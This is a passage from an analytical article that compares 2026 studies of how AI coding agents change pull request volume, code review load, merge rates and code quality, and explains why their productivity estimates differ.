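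| | Drafts a week | Sent back in each round | Review hours needed | Drafts finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 100 | 13% | 115 | 100 |
| More drafts | 136 | 13% | 156 | 109 |
| Worse drafts | 100 | 25% | 133 | 94 |
| More and worse drafts | 136 | 25% | 181 | 94 |

When agents only add drafts, the team finishes nine more a week and another 27 join the queue. When the drafts get worse but their number stays the same, the team finishes fewer than before. When agents add drafts and the drafts also get worse, the team finishes no more than with worse drafts alone, because the reviewers were already working at full capacity, and the queue grows by 42 a week.

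Real firms move labour into review rather than let the queue grow forever. Woodruff reports that, by Chen and Stratton's estimates, labour spent on coding fell by 22.7% after adoption and labour spent on review rose by 43.4%. In the example, 45% more review time would clear all 136 drafts, so a shift of that size should have raised finished work by about a third, but it rose by 14%. The example therefore leaves something out. Each round of review may take more effort than before, as the extra comments suggest, and some approved pull requests may only repair earlier ones.

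The data are consistent with both a larger volume of pull requests and worse drafts. Pull requests waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer to start, as they would if there were more of them. Reviewers then took 58.5% longer to approve them and asked for more changes, which worse drafts would explain. But stricter review rules would have the same effect. One of the engineers Chen and Stratton interviewed described a firm that began to require a senior engineer's approval for AI-generated code after such code had caused outages. According to Pipeline Mag, only one senior engineer could approve changes on this person's project, and reviewed them about once a week.

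In the last row of the table, the team could finish more work by adding review hours or improving its drafts, and doing both would help most. Pipeline Mag calls the drafts the bottleneck and concludes that extra reviewers would address the wrong problem, but that doesn't follow.

However, adding review hours may take time. The reviewer already knew the code in 82.8% of reviews, so a new employee can't take over much of the work right away. AI review tools had not replaced human reviewers either. About 79% of firms had adopted one, but the tools appeared on only 10.8% of pull requests, according to Pipeline Mag's account of the August version.

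Woodruff had expected overworked reviewers to approve code without checking it carefully, but he changed his mind after reading in the paper that bug reports per developer did not significantly change. He now describes review as a safeguard that works under a heavy load. He sensibly cautions that firms that pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most, and that a count of bug reports is a poor measure of serious outages.

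Chen and Stratton also project their model to 2031. If review speed follows its current path, software output rises by 57.8% and levels off, but if review speeds up as fast as coding, output rises by 341.4%. The forecast therefore depends heavily on review. Both figures are weak predictions, since five years is a long time to extend trends from tools this new.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

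Pull requests did double at one mid-sized software company, and its reviewers responded quite differently. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to double their productivity with AI within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The company did not take part in the analysis.

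The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Other changes at the company may have contributed to that rise. To isolate the effect of AI, He et al. compared the change in each developer's output after adoption with the change among coworkers in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level by April 2026, which is less than half of the total increase.

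Even that figure depends on the method. The simplest model, which treats the effect as a single step when a developer adopts AI, gives a rise of 42%, and adjusting for calendar month cuts it to 22%. Two of the newer methods for staggered adoption give 14% and 18%, neither of which is statistically significant. He et al. argue that the newer methods treat the company-wide surge of early 2026 as a calendar effect, although AI caused much of it. They may be right. The estimates could also be too low because some developers counted as non-adopters may have used the company's in-house agents, which left no usage logs.

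A public target gives developers a reason to inflate their numbers by splitting work into smaller pull requests. He et al. looked for this and found little sign of it. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and extra working days accounted for at most a fifth of the gain in output. Output also rose when each developer began using AI, not when the target was announced.

These checks are persuasive about whether developers split their work into smaller pull requests, but less so about whether the added work was valuable, because larger pull requests don't necessarily contain more useful work. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times and new features 2.1 times, but without records of the company's issues, nobody can tell whether the fixes repaired old faults or new ones. The company's spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026.

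### Where the extra reviews went

The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, because it also had more developers, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. He and colleagues describe this as a doubling of the load on each reviewer. But people reviewed a smaller share of the work than before:

- The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%.
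- The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%.
- The share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

By a rough calculation, each reviewer therefore handled about 1.6 times as many pull requests as before. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 a year later. The number that no human reviewed grew much faster, from about 11 of those 100 to about 99 of the 310.

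The company seems to have avoided the queue in Chen and Stratton's data by asking less of its reviewers. Its average review time rose by only about 12% after a developer adopted AI. The target may have encouraged lighter review, since a merged pull request counted towards it whether or not anyone had read the code closely.

Code quality did not visibly decline. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed about the same, and bug fixes did not follow AI-written changes unusually often. This is reassuring about sudden failures but gives little evidence about defects that go unnoticed. He et al. also warn that their measures miss outages and code that will be hard to maintain.

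### Microsoft's command-line agents

*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studied Microsoft engineers who began using Claude Code or GitHub Copilot CLI in early 2026. Programmers give these agents instructions in a text window instead of a code editor. The engineers already had Copilot's code completion, chat and agent mode, so the study measures the effect of adding command-line agents to existing AI tools.

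*CLI Coding Agent Adoption at Scale*, a summary, reports that engineers who adopted the agents merged 24% more pull requests than predicted without them (95% interval 14.5% to 33.7%). The researchers based this prediction on the output of engineers who did not adopt the agents. The gain showed no clear decline over four months.

The researchers also compared each engineer's weeks of heavy and light use. Engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used the agents on three days, and 50% more in weeks when they used them on five or more days. These figures are harder to interpret, because a week with few meetings and a lot of code to write will have more agent use and more pull requests even if the agents don't speed up the work.

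The odds that an engineer would try Copilot CLI more than tripled when over a quarter of their wider peer group used it. Engineers may have copied their colleagues, or whole groups may have started together because they had a suitable project, in which case the project could explain part of the 24%. The study also did not examine quality or finished features.

### Reviews changed without agents too

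He et al. report that human review became thinner as agents spread at the company with the target, but they have no comparison group because the trend covers the whole company. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026, presented at the software engineering conference ESEM) shows why a comparison matters. It followed 669 developers in 103 projects that had adopted agents and 228 developers in projects with no agent activity.

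After projects adopted coding agents, their reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. Reviews changed in the same way in projects without agents, so Awan attributes the shift to wider changes in how people develop software. A simple before-and-after study would have suggested that agents had made reviewers complacent.

Pull request descriptions became 77% longer with agents, and testing improved by smaller amounts. Awan treats both as signs that developers did not put in less effort, but longer descriptions are poor evidence of human effort because a model can write them in seconds.

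Developers in the comparison projects may also have used AI. A developer who writes code with an agent and submits it under their own name may leave no trace of the agent. If many did so, AI could be one of the wider changes that made reviews more permissive, and subtracting the comparison projects' trend would then remove part of AI's effect.

Earlier use of AI tools can also change the effect of adopting agents. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) reports that open-source projects with no sign of earlier AI tool use made 36% more commits (saved changes to the code) after adopting agents. Projects that had already used AI code editors made only 3% more, an increase that could easily be due to chance. The study compared each group with projects that had the same history of AI tool use.

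The first figure may be too high, since the researchers included only projects with at least ten pull requests by agents, which tends to exclude those that made little use of them. Code also became harder to follow, with a standard measure of complexity rising by 35% and 43%. In the projects with earlier AI tools, though, complexity was already unusually high two months before they started using agents, so agents can't have caused all of the increase.

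### Why the estimates disagree

| Study | What researchers counted | Compared with | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and Stratton, November | Resolved issues | Firms that had not yet adopted agents | +14% |
| He and colleagues | Pull requests | Colleagues in the same months | +46% |
| Murphy-Hill and colleagues | Merged pull requests | A prediction based on non-adopters | +24% |
| Agarwal and colleagues, no earlier AI tools | Commits | Similar projects without agents | +36% |
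| Agarwal and colleagues, earlier AI tools | Commits | Similar projects without agents | +3% |

Much of the disagreement arises because researchers count different things. The same company can have a 46% rise in pull requests and a far smaller rise in finished work. If the two grew in the same proportion as they did across Chen and Stratton's firms, a company with 46% more pull requests would resolve about 18% more issues.

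Demirer, Musolff and Yang found the same narrowing among more than 500,000 developers on GitHub. According to LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, the most autonomous agents raised the lines of code people wrote by 741%, pull requests by 65% and software releases by 20%. Pipeline Mag reports increases of 240% in commits and 30% in releases, perhaps from another version of the paper. The exact figures are uncertain, but in both accounts releases rose much less than coding activity.

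The two studies also count adopters differently. Chen and Stratton's average covers everyone at a firm that adopted agents, while the Microsoft study covers only engineers who chose to use one. Engineers who choose to use an agent probably gain more from it.

The measured effect of agents also depends on the tools the comparison group uses. Microsoft's engineers gained from agents even though they already had other AI tools, but open-source projects that already had such tools gained almost nothing. Most of those projects adopted agents in the spring and summer of 2025, before agents improved that November, so better agents may explain the difference. Paid engineers working on their employer's code may also get changes approved more easily than contributors to a busy public project.

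### How often agents' pull requests get merged

Studies of merge rates also seem to conflict. Agarwal and colleagues cite a study in which maintainers merged 83.8% of 567 pull requests written with Claude Code. Alenezi (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration and the Transformation of Software Engineering Work*, describes 456,535 pull requests by five agents, which maintainers accepted less often than pull requests by people. He and colleagues adjusted for size and found that AI-written pull requests at the company with the doubling target were about as likely to be merged as others by the same author in the same month.

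*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared five coding agents in popular projects. The odds that developers would later reverse a change ranged from half to 1.3 times the baseline, depending on the agent. The median size of Claude Code's pull requests was about eight times that of the other groups', which may be why they took longer to get a first review. An average across all agents hides these differences and can change with the mix of agents in the sample.

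A project can gain more changes even when its merge rate falls. Suppose a programmer submits ten pull requests a month and colleagues merge nine. With an agent, the programmer submits 20 and colleagues merge 14. The merge rate falls from 90% to 70%, but the project gets five more changes a month. Reviewers have more work, because they now have to deal with six rejected pull requests instead of one.

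### Who does the reviewing

A coding agent makes a pull request easier to produce but no easier for a colleague to check. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 people with experience of code review in 31 countries. Most did not describe AI authorship as a reason to reject a change, but they wanted evidence that a person understood it, had tested it beyond the automatic checks and would maintain it after it was merged. When this evidence is missing, the reviewer has to work out what the author did not, and Rahman and colleagues call this leftover work "reviewability debt".

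Other cited research supports the idea that generated code takes more reviewing. In 278,790 review conversations, human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for code written by people. Many pull requests from agents got no review. These findings are compatible if reviewers ignore some agent work and have to spend longer on the rest.

AI-generated contributions may make it harder for newcomers to get their work accepted into open-source projects. A study of 294 projects found that the merge rate for one-time contributors was 18% lower than would be expected without AI-generated contributions. Maintainers with too many plausible-looking pull requests to read have good reason to favour people they know, which makes it hard for newcomers who have done careful work to get noticed.

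Some projects have begun to write policies on AI, including 118 of the 1,000 most popular on GitHub. Most of those 118 policies allowed AI-assisted contributions, 51% required contributors to disclose AI use, and 74% required human involvement. The disclosure rules depend on contributors' honesty, but the experiments on trust suggest that admitting to AI use can count against them.

Few companies seem to have a consistent way of reviewing AI-generated code. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. Review capacity was the main bottleneck for 45%, but only 14% said their organization had clear standards for reviewing AI-generated code and applied them consistently. At 47% of organizations, agents reviewed code they had written themselves. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored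 the survey and benefits from the finding that reviewers are overloaded.

### Frictions outside the review queue

Some of the delay arises before a reviewer sees the code. At the company with the doubling target, AI raised a developer's output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022. In older ones the gain was 12%, which could be due to chance. The newer repositories also use more modern technology, so age may not be the cause. The difference could also come from unwritten knowledge, which may have slowed developers in METR's first trial.

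Managers at that company produced about 86% more pull requests after adopting AI, a larger increase than any group of engineers had. Many had written little code before, so a modest number of extra pull requests could produce a large percentage increase. The extra work may be less welcome when junior engineers review it, since they may find it awkward to send back their boss's code.

CodeRabbit's chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that firms have also lost an earlier check on what gets built. When engineers' time was expensive, product managers decided which ideas were worth building before anyone wrote code. Now anyone can turn an idea into a pull request, so reviewers may end up judging whether a feature should exist as well as whether its code works. Gill has a product to sell, but his point is plausible. Faster review alone would not solve the problem, because a reviewer can approve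 sound code for a feature that nobody needs.

Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that Demirer and colleagues expect AI to ease these later bottlenecks as it improves. AI could help people review code or review it for them. The number of merged pull requests would rise in either case, so firms would also need to track faults found after release and whether anyone on the team can still explain the code.
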